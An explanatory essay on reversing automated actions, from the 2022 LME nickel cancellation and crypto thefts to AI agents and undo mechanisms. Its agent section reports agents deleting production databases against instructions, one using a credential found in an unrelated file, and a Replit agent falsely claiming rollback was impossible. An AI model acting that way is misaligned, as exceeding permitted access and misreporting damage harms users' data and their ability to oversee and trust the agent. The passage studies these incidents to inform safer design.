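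LME Clear demanded about $7 billion of extra margin that Monday, and three members paid late. Four or five members suggested a price limit or an automatic halt. At 4 p.m., a committee of the exchange's board considered a limit and decided against it. The committee worried about blocking a genuine price move and expected the price to fall when the market reopened.

### The price bands that staff switched off

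The LME had two sets of price bands. One limited the gap between consecutive trades. The other, wider set limited how far the price could move in an hour. Before 7 March, it had never blocked a trade in any metal.

From 1 a.m. to 7:30 a.m. London time, a team of two in Hong Kong usually watched the market. They saw the price bands as protection against typing errors and faulty programs. If a band rejected an order, the trader could contact them and confirm that the price was intentional. Staff therefore reviewed individual trades, but only to check that traders meant the prices they entered, as traders in a short squeeze do.

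Early on Monday the team had raised the hourly limit from $2,350 to $6,000. They also asked for and got London's permission to switch the bands off. Nobody told them that senior managers were worried about margin calls, or that they should phone if the price kept rising overnight.

| London time, 8 March | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | about $49,200 | Trading opens |
| 2:54 | $53,980 | The team emails an alert to mailboxes that nobody reads at night |
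| 4:49 | $60,000 | The team switches off the bands |
| 5:50 | above $70,000 | Chief executive Matthew Chamberlain, awake since 5:30, concludes that the market is disorderly |
| 6:08 | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| 7:24 | about $80,000 | LME Clear puts the next margin calls at $19.75 billion |
| 8:15 | above $80,000 | The LME suspends nickel trading |
| 12:05 | | The LME announces the cancellation |

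After the price bands were lifted, the price rose by more than $41,000 in 79 minutes. At a maximum of $6,000 an hour, it could have risen by only about $7,900 in that time.

The High Court judges, Swift and Bright, thought that switching off the price bands had made no real difference, because LME executives gave evidence that staff would have let genuine trades through anyway. The FCA concluded in 2025 that switching them off had let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have. The exchange replied that the regulator had not found that the bands could have prevented the underlying disorder, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025).

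The exchange is right that no price band could have removed the short positions. But the speed of the rise determined the size of the margin call due at 9 a.m. A price of $80,000 produced a call of $19.75 billion, or about $0.6 billion for every $1,000 above Monday's close. If the call grows in proportion to the price, and staff do not wave trades through, other responses would have had roughly these results:

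| Response | Highest possible price at 7 a.m. | Margin call |
|---|---|---|
| Halt trading at 4:49 | $60,000 | $7.4 billion |
| Keep the original limit of $2,350 an hour all night | $62,200 | $8.7 billion |
| Keep the limit of $6,000 an hour after 4:49 | $73,100 | $15.5 billion |
| Switch off the bands (what happened) | $80,000 | $19.75 billion |

The first two margin calls are only a little larger than Monday's, which members had barely managed to pay. A working price band would have helped mainly by giving managers time to wake up and halt trading.

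### The decision to cancel

The suspension stopped new trades but did not settle the margin due on the old ones. At 9 a.m. Chamberlain and at least 24 other executives met online for 52 minutes to discuss four options:

| Option | Objection |
|---|---|
| Let the trades stand and base margin on that morning's prices | Calls of $19.75 billion, with at least five members expected to default |
| Let the trades stand and base margin on Monday's closing price | LME Clear might hold too little money if nickel was really worth more, and some members might still default |
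| Let the trades stand at adjusted prices | Traders would be bound to prices they had never agreed to |
| Cancel the trades | Sellers would lose their profits |

They feared the first option most. If a member defaults, LME Clear takes over its short positions and has to buy nickel to close them, which raises the price and can cause further defaults. Adrian Farnham, LME Clear's chief executive, called this a "death spiral" in evidence quoted in the Court of Appeal's judgment, *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (Males, 2024).

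The case against the second option is weaker. It would have required extra margin of $570 million according to the Court of Appeal, or $750 million according to the High Court, which is around a tenth of Monday's calls. Farnham argued that nobody knew the true price on 8 March, so using Monday's would be far too risky. But after the cancellation, LME Clear used Monday's price for all existing positions until the market reopened, although those positions were just as exposed if nickel was really worth $80,000. His other argument, that members who had struggled on Monday might not manage even a small further call, was plausible, since two had said they were out of cash.

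The executives also had to decide how far back to cancel trades. Nobody at the meeting could say when trading had become disorderly, so Chamberlain chose Monday's close, the last point he considered sound. That price was already 66 percent above Friday's, and at least one manager had attributed most of the rise to the squeeze. Traders who had sold at $48,000 on Monday afternoon kept their profits. The exchange cancelled trades that the trading firm Jane Street had made from 1:37 a.m. on Tuesday, when the price was at most about 12 percent above Monday's close.

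### Who paid

Suppose a fund has options to buy nickel at $25,000 a tonne. At 7 a.m. it sells at $80,000 to a company that sold short at $29,000 and is now buying to close its position. The results per tonne are:

| | If the trade stands | After cancellation, at Monday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | gains $55,000 | gains $23,078 |
| Company | loses $51,000 | loses $19,078 |

The cancellation moves $31,922 a tonne from the fund to the company. It also reopens the company's short position, so the company still has to buy nickel later at an unknown price.

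Elliott, a US investment firm, was in the fund's position. In 2021 it had bet that nickel would rise, buying options at $23,000 to $27,000. It put its lost profit at $456 million, and Jane Street put its own at $15 million. Jane Street said it had sued because "market participants should have confidence that trades entered in good faith are respected" (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*).

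#### Cancelling an error and cancelling an outcome

An erroneous trade stands out from the prices around it, but on 8 March the prices around each trade were just as high, so the LME had to judge whether the whole market was disorderly. It could not use its rule for errors and relied on a broader power to cancel any trade where it "considers it appropriate". The courts read this power as covering only exceptional cases, but no law defines a disorderly market. A trader selling at 4:30 a.m. could not have worked out whether the sale would stand, whereas US traders can now mostly calculate in advance whether a trade will be cancelled.

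The LME's best argument was that defaults would have hurt everyone who traded metals there, including people with no position in nickel. If so, the morning's sellers bore the cost of a cancellation that benefited the whole market. Compensation could have spread that cost, but UK law protects exchanges from most claims for damages over their regulatory decisions.

#### Minutes and hours

The exchange could also have cancelled fewer trades if it had acted sooner. Chamberlain had concluded by 5:50 that the market was disorderly, but trading continued for almost two and a half hours, and Jane Street was still selling at 8:14. A halt at 5:50 would have come before the peak and would not have undone any trades already made. By 12:05 some of the trades were more than ten hours old. Traders who had used them to hedge private contracts lost the hedges but still held the contracts.

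### In court

Elliott and Jane Street challenged the cancellation as unlawful. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) explains that the exchange's immunity does not cover claims under the Human Rights Act, so the two firms sought damages for interference with their property.

The High Court rejected both claims on 29 November 2023. The main arguments were these:

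- **Power to cancel.** The firms said that published procedures for errors limited the LME's power. The judges held that the broader power stood on its own.
- **Consultation.** The LME had heard from members who feared margin calls but not from the sellers. The judges thought that the matter was too urgent for consultation and that the sellers' views were obvious anyway. Trading in other metals was continuing, and members close to default could have taken on more risk there.
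- **Investigation.** Chamberlain had decided that the market was disorderly within about 20 minutes of waking up, without knowing about the short squeeze or the missing bands. The judges held that he needed to know only that no news about nickel itself could explain the price.
- **Property.** Jane Street's completed contracts were property, but it had accepted the LME's rules, including the power to cancel. Elliott's trades had not finished clearing, so the judges held that it had no property to lose.

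The judges asked whether a reasonable exchange could have cancelled the trades, not whether cancelling was the best choice. They gave wide latitude to specialists acting in an emergency.

Elliott appealed and lost on 7 October 2024. Males disagreed with the High Court on one point of principle, holding that agreeing to a power to cancel does not mean accepting weaker legal protection against its misuse. But he thought it almost inevitable that the exchange would judge the market disorderly. The appeal judges also accepted that the trades were property, according to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*, but held that the exchange's power to cancel had limited Elliott's rights from the start.

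On 29 January 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal. The LME's page on the litigation, *Judicial review*, reports that three other groups of claimants, 11 firms in all, then dropped their cases.

### The regulator's findings

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because the exchange settled early. It was the FCA's first enforcement action against a UK investment exchange. The FCA criticised the LME's conduct in the years and hours before the cancellation, when the exchange could have avoided having to make that choice, but did not question the cancellation itself.

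Only senior managers could declare the market disorderly, but the operations staff were the only people watching it live, and the LME had never trained them to treat an extreme price move as a sign of disorder. Staff had been switching off the price bands in volatile markets since at least March 2021, although the LME had no written policy on doing so. An internal report in October 2021 warned that this practice left the market unprotected against errors.

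An outside reviewer had told the LME in January 2021 that its controls would do little to restrain prices in a volatile market. The exchange replied that the reviewer had overlooked the hourly limit. But when staff switched off the other price band in volatile markets, the hourly limit was switched off too. The LME had also never told traders that the limit existed.

Senior managers learned around 9 March that the bands had been switched off. They did not tell the FCA until 19 May, although it had asked about the bands on 6 April. The FCA did not think they had meant to mislead it, but counted the delay against the exchange.

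### What the exchange changed

Nickel trading resumed on 16 March, after Tsingshan's banks had agreed to support the company. Prices can now move no more than 15 percent a day from the previous close. Under that limit, nickel would have needed nine trading days to get from Friday's close to the peak it reached on Tuesday morning. That would have given members days to raise cash and LME managers days to find out who was short. But a company desperate to buy may find no sellers at the limit and remain stuck with its losing position.

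Members now report their clients' large private positions every week, which addresses what the FCA considered the largest cause of the price rise. The LME kept nickel closed during Asian hours until March 2023, when it also announced better real-time monitoring and a better method for setting daily limits.

None of these changes narrows the LME's power to cancel trades. The LME could not give up that power, because the Court of Appeal held that the law requires the exchange to have it, as City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024) reported.

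## What can and cannot be undone after automated systems act

The LME could cancel the nickel trades on its own books, but not the private contracts that some of those trades had hedged. The same difficulty arises with cryptocurrencies and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide what to do with other software. People in these fields use the word "rollback" for four different remedies.

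### Four remedies for one mistake

Suppose a broker's program buys 1,000 shares at $50 by mistake, and the price then falls to $49. The broker might get out of it in any of these ways:

| Remedy | What happens | Where it leaves the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a record | The broker reloads last night's copy of its database | The database shows no purchase, but the broker still owes $50,000 for the shares |
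| Cancelling the transaction | The exchange voids the trade | It owes nothing and owns nothing |
| Compensating action | The broker sells the shares at $49 | It has no shares and has lost $1,000 |
| Compensation in money | Whoever caused the error pays the broker $1,000 | It still has the shares, but no loss |

Restoring the record of a trade fully undoes it only if nothing outside the record has changed. Cancelling a trade takes away the counterparty's gain or loss, while a compensating action leaves it in place.

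The term "compensating action" has a precise meaning in database research. A long transaction, such as booking a whole trip, can lock the records it uses and keep other customers waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting it into short transactions that take effect at once, each paired with a second transaction that compensates for it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the steps already taken. For example, if a travel site reserves a flight and a hotel and the customer's card then fails, the system cancels the hotel, then the flight.

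Compensating differs from restoring because other people can act between the steps. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, a trip booking adds one, and another customer then books, making 42. Restoring the count to 40 would wipe out the other customer's booking, whereas a compensating transaction subtracts one and leaves 41. Even this doesn't undo everything. If the trip had briefly taken the last seat, the system would have turned away anyone who tried to book in the meantime, and those people may have flown with another airline.

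### Five conditions for reversing a trade

A US stock exchange can usually cancel a trade on the day it happens because it has a complete record of the trade that both sides accept, it knows which brokers were involved, and those brokers have agreed to obey its rules. The shares and money also don't change hands until the next business day, and in a few hours most buyers have done little that depends on the trade.

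Take a mistaken sale of 1,000 shares, worth $40 each, at a penny, and remove the conditions one at a time:

- If the two brokers' records disagree about the price and there is no common record, nobody can show that the sale was a mistake.
- If the buyer used a stolen identity and has emptied the account, the seller has a valid claim but nobody to collect from.
- If the shares have already changed hands, cancelling the trade means making the buyer give back $40,000 of shares in return for $10. The buyer may refuse or be bankrupt.
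- If the sale took place on a foreign venue whose rules let it stand, the seller's exchange can declare it void without getting the shares back.
- If the buyer has resold the shares, either the later buyers lose theirs or the first buyer has to find replacements at the market price. Some traders faced this risk when US exchanges cancelled trades in 2010.

A delay helps mainly because it leaves less time for later actions, which can follow very quickly when software is trading. Suppose a thief splits stolen money between two accounts, and every ten minutes each account passes its share on to two new ones. After an hour the money is in 128 accounts, and reversing the theft means undoing 254 transfers. Some of the last recipients may be shopkeepers who have already handed over goods.

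### Ledgers built to be final

A blockchain is a ledger that thousands of computers copy and update under shared rules. The record is complete and public, but no official can void an entry, and most transfers are final within minutes. Users of the Ethereum blockchain once reversed a theft of its currency, Ether.

#### The DAO, 2016

On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and moved a large part of its Ether to a separate account. The fund's code blocked withdrawals from that account until 27 July. Meanwhile, volunteers moved the rest of the fund's money out of the attacker's reach.

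In Wilcke (2016), *To fork or not to fork*, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, said that neither it nor any other single body could decide whether to return the money, and asked the community. Most operators then installed software containing a one-time exception to the rules. On 20 July this exception moved about 12 million Ether from the attacker's and the volunteers' accounts to a new one, from which the fund's investors could withdraw their money. Ethereum's co-founder reported in Buterin (2016), *Hard Fork Completed*, that roughly 85 percent of the miners, the operators who added new entries to the ledger, were using the new software.

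The exception was closer to a compensating action than to a full rollback, which is what Fortune (2016) called it. It changed a few balances and left everyone else's transactions since 17 June in place. It worked, even though nobody knew who the attacker was, because the stolen Ether had not moved and everybody could see where it was.

The condition of having an authority that everyone accepts was only partly met. Some operators rejected the exception and kept running the old ledger as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, where the theft still stands. According to *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016), the Ethereum Foundation put its resources into the new ledger but did not oppose the use of its code for other ledgers.

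#### Bybit, 2025

On 21 February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion of Ether from the exchange Bybit. They had altered its software so that the theft looked like a legitimate transaction, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. Some people called for another reversal, but Ethereum developer Tim Beiko called this "technically intractable" (Sherwood News). He noted that The DAO's code had frozen the money for about a month, while Bybit's thieves had already moved theirs (CoinGape).

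Returning the ledger to its state before the theft would have recovered the money, but it would also have erased every payment, loan and trade made on Ethereum since then. The Bybit theft therefore failed the test on delay and on later actions. Investigators attributed it to North Korea's Lazarus Group, so the party was known this time, but that did not help anyone get the money back.

Blockworks' *The Ethereum 'rollback' idea was a joke* rightly notes that a reversal isn't impossible but would take an existential crisis. The DAO's 12 million Ether was about a seventh of all the Ether in existence. The Bybit theft was worth far more in dollars but involved only about a third of one percent of the supply, so too few people had enough at stake to accept the damage a reversal would do to everyone else.

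#### The liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025 a crash in cryptocurrencies wiped out a record $19 billion of positions that traders had built with borrowed money. Exchanges liquidate such positions by selling the borrower's collateral when it no longer safely covers the loan. On Binance, the largest exchange, three tokens that traders used as collateral briefly fell far below their normal value.

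Suppose a trader has borrowed $800 against 1,000 tokens that are normally worth $1 each. The price on the exchange drops to 65 cents, the exchange sells the tokens for $650, and the price then returns to $1. The trader has lost $200, the difference between the tokens' normal value and the loan. The exchange is $150 short on the loan, and whoever bought the tokens has gained $350. Cancelling the sale would take the $350 back from the buyer. If the exchange instead pays the trader $200 and absorbs the $150, the buyer keeps the gain.

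Binance paid about $283 million to users of the three tokens, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). Two days later it announced another $300 million for customers and $100 million in low-cost loans for institutions (Bloomberg, *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff*, 2025).

Binance knew its customers, kept its own ledger and set its own rules, so it could have cancelled trades more easily than anyone on Ethereum. But its market never closes and trades settle at once, so buyers could have resold the tokens within minutes. Paying compensation was therefore probably simpler than cancelling the trades.

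Binance still had to decide which losses to compensate. Its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* puts the market's low at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC and the severe fall in the three tokens after 21:36. On that timeline, traders ruined by the general crash had no claim to the first payment. The timeline also suits Binance, since it implies that the exchange's problems did not start the crash. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, called accusations that Binance had started it "far-fetched," according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

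### When AI agents delete data

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building software with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live production database, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. It then told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all the earlier versions. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, as he wrote in a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

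The deletion could be undone because Replit's platform had kept copies that the agent could not destroy. The agent's answer was more dangerous than the deletion, because Lemkin might have believed it and given up on recovering the data. People who run agents should therefore check the platform's own records before accepting an agent's account of the damage. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of test and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent.

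#### PocketOS, April 2026

The best-documented case is the deletion of production data at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder described the deletion in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and its hosting company, Railway, gave its own account in Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

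On Friday 24 April, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) was working in PocketOS's test environment when a login failed. It searched for other credentials and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete data. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. This took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. Crane had instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked.

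The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Restoring the old backup also left PocketOS's database without the companies that had signed up in the previous three months, though the payment service was still billing them.

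Railway had disaster backups at another site and recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The recovery could not undo Saturday's disruption. Any bookings the rental firms took on the old copy in the meantime would also have had to be merged into the recovered one.

Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the deletion harmless. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly got no delay. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The agent's token gave it far more power than its task required. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that the setup process hadn't made the choice obvious.

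#### Other cases in 2026

Other owners fared worse. In July, an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database that it mistook for a test one, and backups recovered only some of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026). In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*), destroying months of editing a few weeks before the release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

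*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and the list doesn't show how often agents fail. In the detailed cases, the outcome depended on whether a recent copy existed somewhere the agent's credentials couldn't reach.

### Building undo into agents' tools

In *GoEX* (2024), Patil, Zhang and colleagues argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than to check the action beforehand. Their system therefore lets the agent act first and gives the user a way to undo the result. It offers two methods for undoing changes to databases and files.

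GoEX describes two ways to undo a language model's changes to a database. In the first, reversal, the model writes both the action and a second action meant to reverse it, and GoEX tests the pair on a small imitation of the database. Other users can keep working in the meantime, but the reverse action may be wrong, and the test can't show what will happen if somebody else changes the data between the action and its reversal. In the second, versioning, the database holds the change as provisional until the user accepts or rejects it. This guarantees a clean undo, but other users may have to wait.

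Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. For these, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting access. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or give the agent the password for a messaging service but not for a bank. This can fail when a credential grants more access than its owner realises, as happened at PocketOS.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems through which users could request the reversal of an agent's dealings with other people, much as banks void fraudulent payments. Two users might let their agents trade on condition that the deal is reversed if a neutral monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. A messaging service could also withdraw harmful messages before they spread from agent to agent.

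Chan and colleagues also saw drawbacks to easy reversal. Merchants can't plan well if customers' agents keep undoing orders, much as the fear of cancellation kept market makers away during the Flash Crash. Easy reversal may also make developers and users careless, because somebody else bears the loss from their mistakes. They suggested charging for reversals like insurance, with premiums or a deductible. If a user pays $100 to reverse a $500 mistake, the user still has a reason to supervise the agent.

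The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of some kind in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory. These include mechanisms for correcting an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world. Correcting memory is the easiest. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that a developer can always cut an agent's working memory back to an earlier point, but can only sometimes return the outside world to its earlier state. Resetting the memory without reversing the agent's actions is risky, because an agent with no record of a payment may pay again. Withdrawing a faulty version of an AI model also doesn't reverse anything the model has already done.

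Newer systems borrow directly from sagas. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SagaLLM, which prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. POLAR itself plans a recovery sequence before the agent acts, so the person approving the action can see how it could be undone.

### Tests of recovery

Before anyone can undo a payment, they have to know whether it went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this problem using 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription. Each agent did each task once normally and once with a fault in which the service carried out the request but its confirmation never arrived. Two small open models succeeded in 84 percent of the normal runs. With the fault, they recovered in only 47 percent of the cases they could otherwise handle.

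The usual response to a missing confirmation is to try again, which can charge the customer twice. Simple retrying caused duplicate effects in 53 percent of trials. With simple retrying, two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. They completed 79 percent of the normal runs, but recovered in only 21 percent of cases and caused duplicates in 58 percent of trials.

The timing of the fault made a large difference. On four of the tasks, the commercial models recovered in these shares of the cases they could normally complete:

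| Method | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Try again with a reference number | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

The reference number lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it, but only a few of the services supported this. When Sah and colleagues added the feature to all 12 tasks, the commercial models recovered in 97 percent of cases and caused no duplicates. The most effective fix was therefore to change the services rather than the agents. This result comes from simulated services with one fault at a time. Despite its name, the benchmark mostly measures whether an agent can finish a task safely, not whether it can reverse one.

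Waghmare and Sufi (2026) hold in *Can You Undo It?* that an agent can restore something exactly only if it has a full record of the earlier state and can write that state back without anyone's help, and only if no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 31 restorable, 18 compensable at a limited cost, 39 hard to recover from and 115 irreversible.

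These labels are only drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of AI suggestions, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the originals, and most of the others were more pessimistic. So even the people who designed the classes found it hard to apply them consistently.

Their experiments with files are more solid. An agent edited a file, a person edited it afterward, and the researchers tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the person's work in all eight trials. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit in the four trials where the two edits were in different paragraphs. Where both had changed the same line, the merging program stopped and left the file for a person to sort out. Databases had the same problem as the flight reservations, since deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added to it.

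### Five actions compared

The table below applies the five conditions to mistakes an agent might make, assuming somebody notices within an hour. A leaked secret is the hardest to classify because changing a stolen password is a compensating action that makes the stolen one useless, but nothing comparable exists for a leaked medical diagnosis.

| Action | Complete record | Known parties | Delay before it is final | Accepted authority | Few later actions | Best remedy |
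|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | Yes, if the system saved the old version | Yes | Yes, as long as the old version exists | Yes, the file's owner | Yes, unless others have edited it | Restore the old version or merge |
| Bank payment | Yes | Usually | Sometimes, but not for instant transfers | Yes, banks and courts | Until the recipient spends the money | Cancel it or obtain a refund |
| Sent message | Yes | The recipients, but not people they forward it to | A few seconds on some services | Only over the service's own copies | No, once someone has acted on it | Delete it and send a correction |
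| Leaked secret | No, because copying may leave no trace | Rarely | No | No | No | Change a password; pay compensation for a private fact |
| Physical injury | Partly | Usually | No | Courts can order payment but not recovery | No | Medical care and compensation |

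## Can halts and cancellations replace review of single actions?

Share trades are easier to reverse than most other actions, and US exchanges can stop trading in a stock on every venue at once. If a person's approval of each action is unnecessary anywhere, it should be unnecessary here. The argument for doing without it has seven premises:

1. People cannot review trades as fast as computers make them.
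2. A failure soon shows in the price, which everyone can see.
3. A threshold can tell a failure from a legitimate price change.
4. Stopping trading does little harm.
5. The stop reaches every venue.
6. Exchanges can undo the trades made before the stop.
7. People judge better after a pause than during a rush.

People are too slow to review every trade, but it doesn't follow that halts and cancellations can replace that review. The argument needs its other six premises to support that conclusion.

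### Speed

US stocks traded an average of 111,948,312 times a day in 2025, according to FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026). Reviewing each trade for ten seconds would take about 48,000 people working the whole trading day without a break, and many prices would change before each review was finished.

People could instead approve the instruction that starts a series of trades, as Citigroup's trader did before the Nordic crash of 2022. The FCA found that the bank's software listed 711 warnings in a single box, with only the first 18 lines visible, and that the trader overrode every warning the system allowed traders to override. A second box showed a total of about $196 billion. The trader had meant to sell $58 million but clicked "OK". Automatic controls blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion order.

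*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in software built on language models, warns that review of every output becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to check.

Reviewing Knight Capital's customer orders in 2012 would not have helped either, because all 212 were genuine and the fault lay in the software that turned them into 4 million trades. But the SEC found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that a second technician could have prevented the disaster by checking that the new code was on all eight servers. The premise therefore holds fully for single trades, but it is no argument against having people review the few decisions that lead to those trades.

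### Price as a warning sign

The Flash Crash was visible in prices within minutes, but prices were a poor guide to Knight's failure. In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to a price move of over 5 percent. The signal was weaker or absent in the other 79.

The clearest sign was the unwanted shares piling up in a Knight account with a $2 million limit. No software enforced the limit, and the firm ended the episode with positions worth about $6.65 billion. Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened, but the monitoring program had no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and ran late when trading was heavy.

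The premise holds partly, for failures large enough to overwhelm the other orders in a stock. Where prices barely moved, the people who traded with Knight got roughly normal prices. That is enough for the market as a whole, whose rules exist to protect prices, but it doesn't help a firm that is ruining itself at reasonable prices.

### What a threshold can tell apart

Dekker and Woods (1999) studied a related problem in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They distinguish an anomaly, in which a process departs from what people expect, from an exception, in which the people handling the process are not coping. A price threshold detects only anomalies, so it cannot distinguish the 7 percent falls of March 2020, when investors were reacting sensibly to a pandemic, from an equally large fall caused by a mistaken order.

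Dekker and Woods add that designers typically set threshold alarms to go off too early or too late. Citigroup's limit of $2 billion for each stock in a basket was too high to be effective, according to the FCA. When the pandemic began, the bank also loosened a control that suspends live orders, and it never checked whether the new level still made sense. Price bands for single stocks have the opposite problem of triggering too early. Eight in nine limit states in 2025 ended without a pause, and some of those were probably false alarms.

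The best defence of price thresholds is that they only have to pick out moves that deserve a short pause, without distinguishing news from error. After the pause, buyers and sellers can move the price freely. This defence depends on pauses doing little harm. Price alone can identify an error only at the extremes, such as a penny for a share of Accenture, where no plausible news could explain the price.

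### The cost and reach of a stop

Daytime pauses interrupt little trading when they are rare. On an average day in 2025, 43 five-minute pauses took up about 215 minutes in total, while some 10,800 securities were each open for 390 minutes. Trading in the average security was therefore paused for about one minute in every 19,500.

A halt does far more harm when it affects many related securities or lasts a long time. Pauses and late openings made funds harder to price in August 2015, and nickel trading in London stayed shut for more than a week in 2022. According to the UK government's *Stock market circuit breakers*, a circuit breaker may affect prices even if it never triggers, because investors anticipate a halt. The premise that halts do little harm holds for a few short pauses, but only partly for anything wider.

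The premise about reach holds almost fully for US stocks, because one regulator has authority over all the venues. Under the SEC's approval of the overnight bands, every venue open at night must have procedures to prevent both trades and displayed prices outside them. The gaps are in related products and in halts that are not part of the common plan:

- The daytime price bands do not cover options, as the LULD Plan Operating Committee notes.
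- When the NYSE halts a stock because buy and sell orders are badly out of balance, other venues can go on trading it.
- The LME could not stop private nickel contracts, or even see them.

The *Report on Trading Halts and Market Closures* from IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, considers the same difficulty across borders, where a halt in one country does not settle what happens to the same shares and their derivatives in another. Regulators can agree on shared halts, but only for markets they know about.

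### Undoing trades

Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the Flash Crash, but a cancellation can leave traders with only one side of a hedged position. The Leap Journal's *SEBI's new trade annulment policy* (2015), a blog post on India's rules, argues that annulling trades casts doubt on their finality and rewards carelessness. It proposes that the firm at fault compensate everyone else.

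Cancellations matter less now that price bands block the worst trades, so since 2022 US exchanges have let nearly all trades inside the bands stand. This supports the conclusion that single actions need no review, but only because the bands prevent bad trades, not because cancellations undo them. The premise that bad trades can be undone holds only for trades that are plainly wrong and that few people have acted on.

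### Better judgement after a pause

Before the market opened on the morning of Knight's failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the old code that was about to cause it, but staff did not act on them. Once trading began, they tried to fix the problem while the system was still sending orders. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the old code then malfunctioned there too.

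Knight's staff had to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading, so this is weaker evidence against trusting people's judgement than it looks. Stopping the system would have limited the loss even if they had then misdiagnosed the fault. A halt helps even when people judge no better afterwards, because their mistakes stop multiplying while they think.

For the market as a whole, the evidence that pauses improve judgement is thin. Drake (2023), in *Discussion of "Why Can't I Trade?"*, found "very little empirical evidence" that halts meet their aims, although halts were becoming more frequent. The five-second pause in 2010 was too short for people to think, and the Chinese halts of 2016 seem to have given investors time to decide to sell. Pauses do give buy orders time to build up, which can improve the price even if traders' judgement is no better.

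### Review by exception

With halts and cancellations, people review by exception, leaving a process alone and looking only at the cases that a rule singles out. The idea is older than computers. Dekker and Woods quote the engineer Frederick Taylor, who recommended in 1911 that managers receive only summaries in which an assistant had marked the unusually good and bad results.

The daily averages for 2025 show how much the rules filter out:

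| Event | Average per day | Trades per event |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 111,948,312 | 1 |
| Straddle state | 4,154 | 27,000 |
| Limit state | 389 | 288,000 |
| Trading pause | 43 | 2.6 million |

A pause happens about once every nine minutes of the trading day, so spending five minutes looking into each would take a little over three and a half hours a day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that checking every action equally would make the workload grow in proportion to the number of actions.

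However, exceptions don't arrive evenly, and the review load is lightest on days when review hardly matters. The 1,278 pauses of 24 August 2015 would have taken about 106 hours to review at the same pace, or 16 people working the whole trading day.

Software starts an ordinary pause, collects orders and calculates the reopening price, and officials don't have to approve the end of the pause. Traders review the price by deciding whether to buy or sell at it, and they lose money if they judge badly. Few other automated systems have thousands of outsiders who can make money by spotting the system's mistakes.

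Halts did not replace checks on single orders either. Six months after the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to have controls that reject orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset limit. Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under this rule. In US markets, software took over the review of single actions from people, and halts deal with what it misses.

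#### Too early or too late

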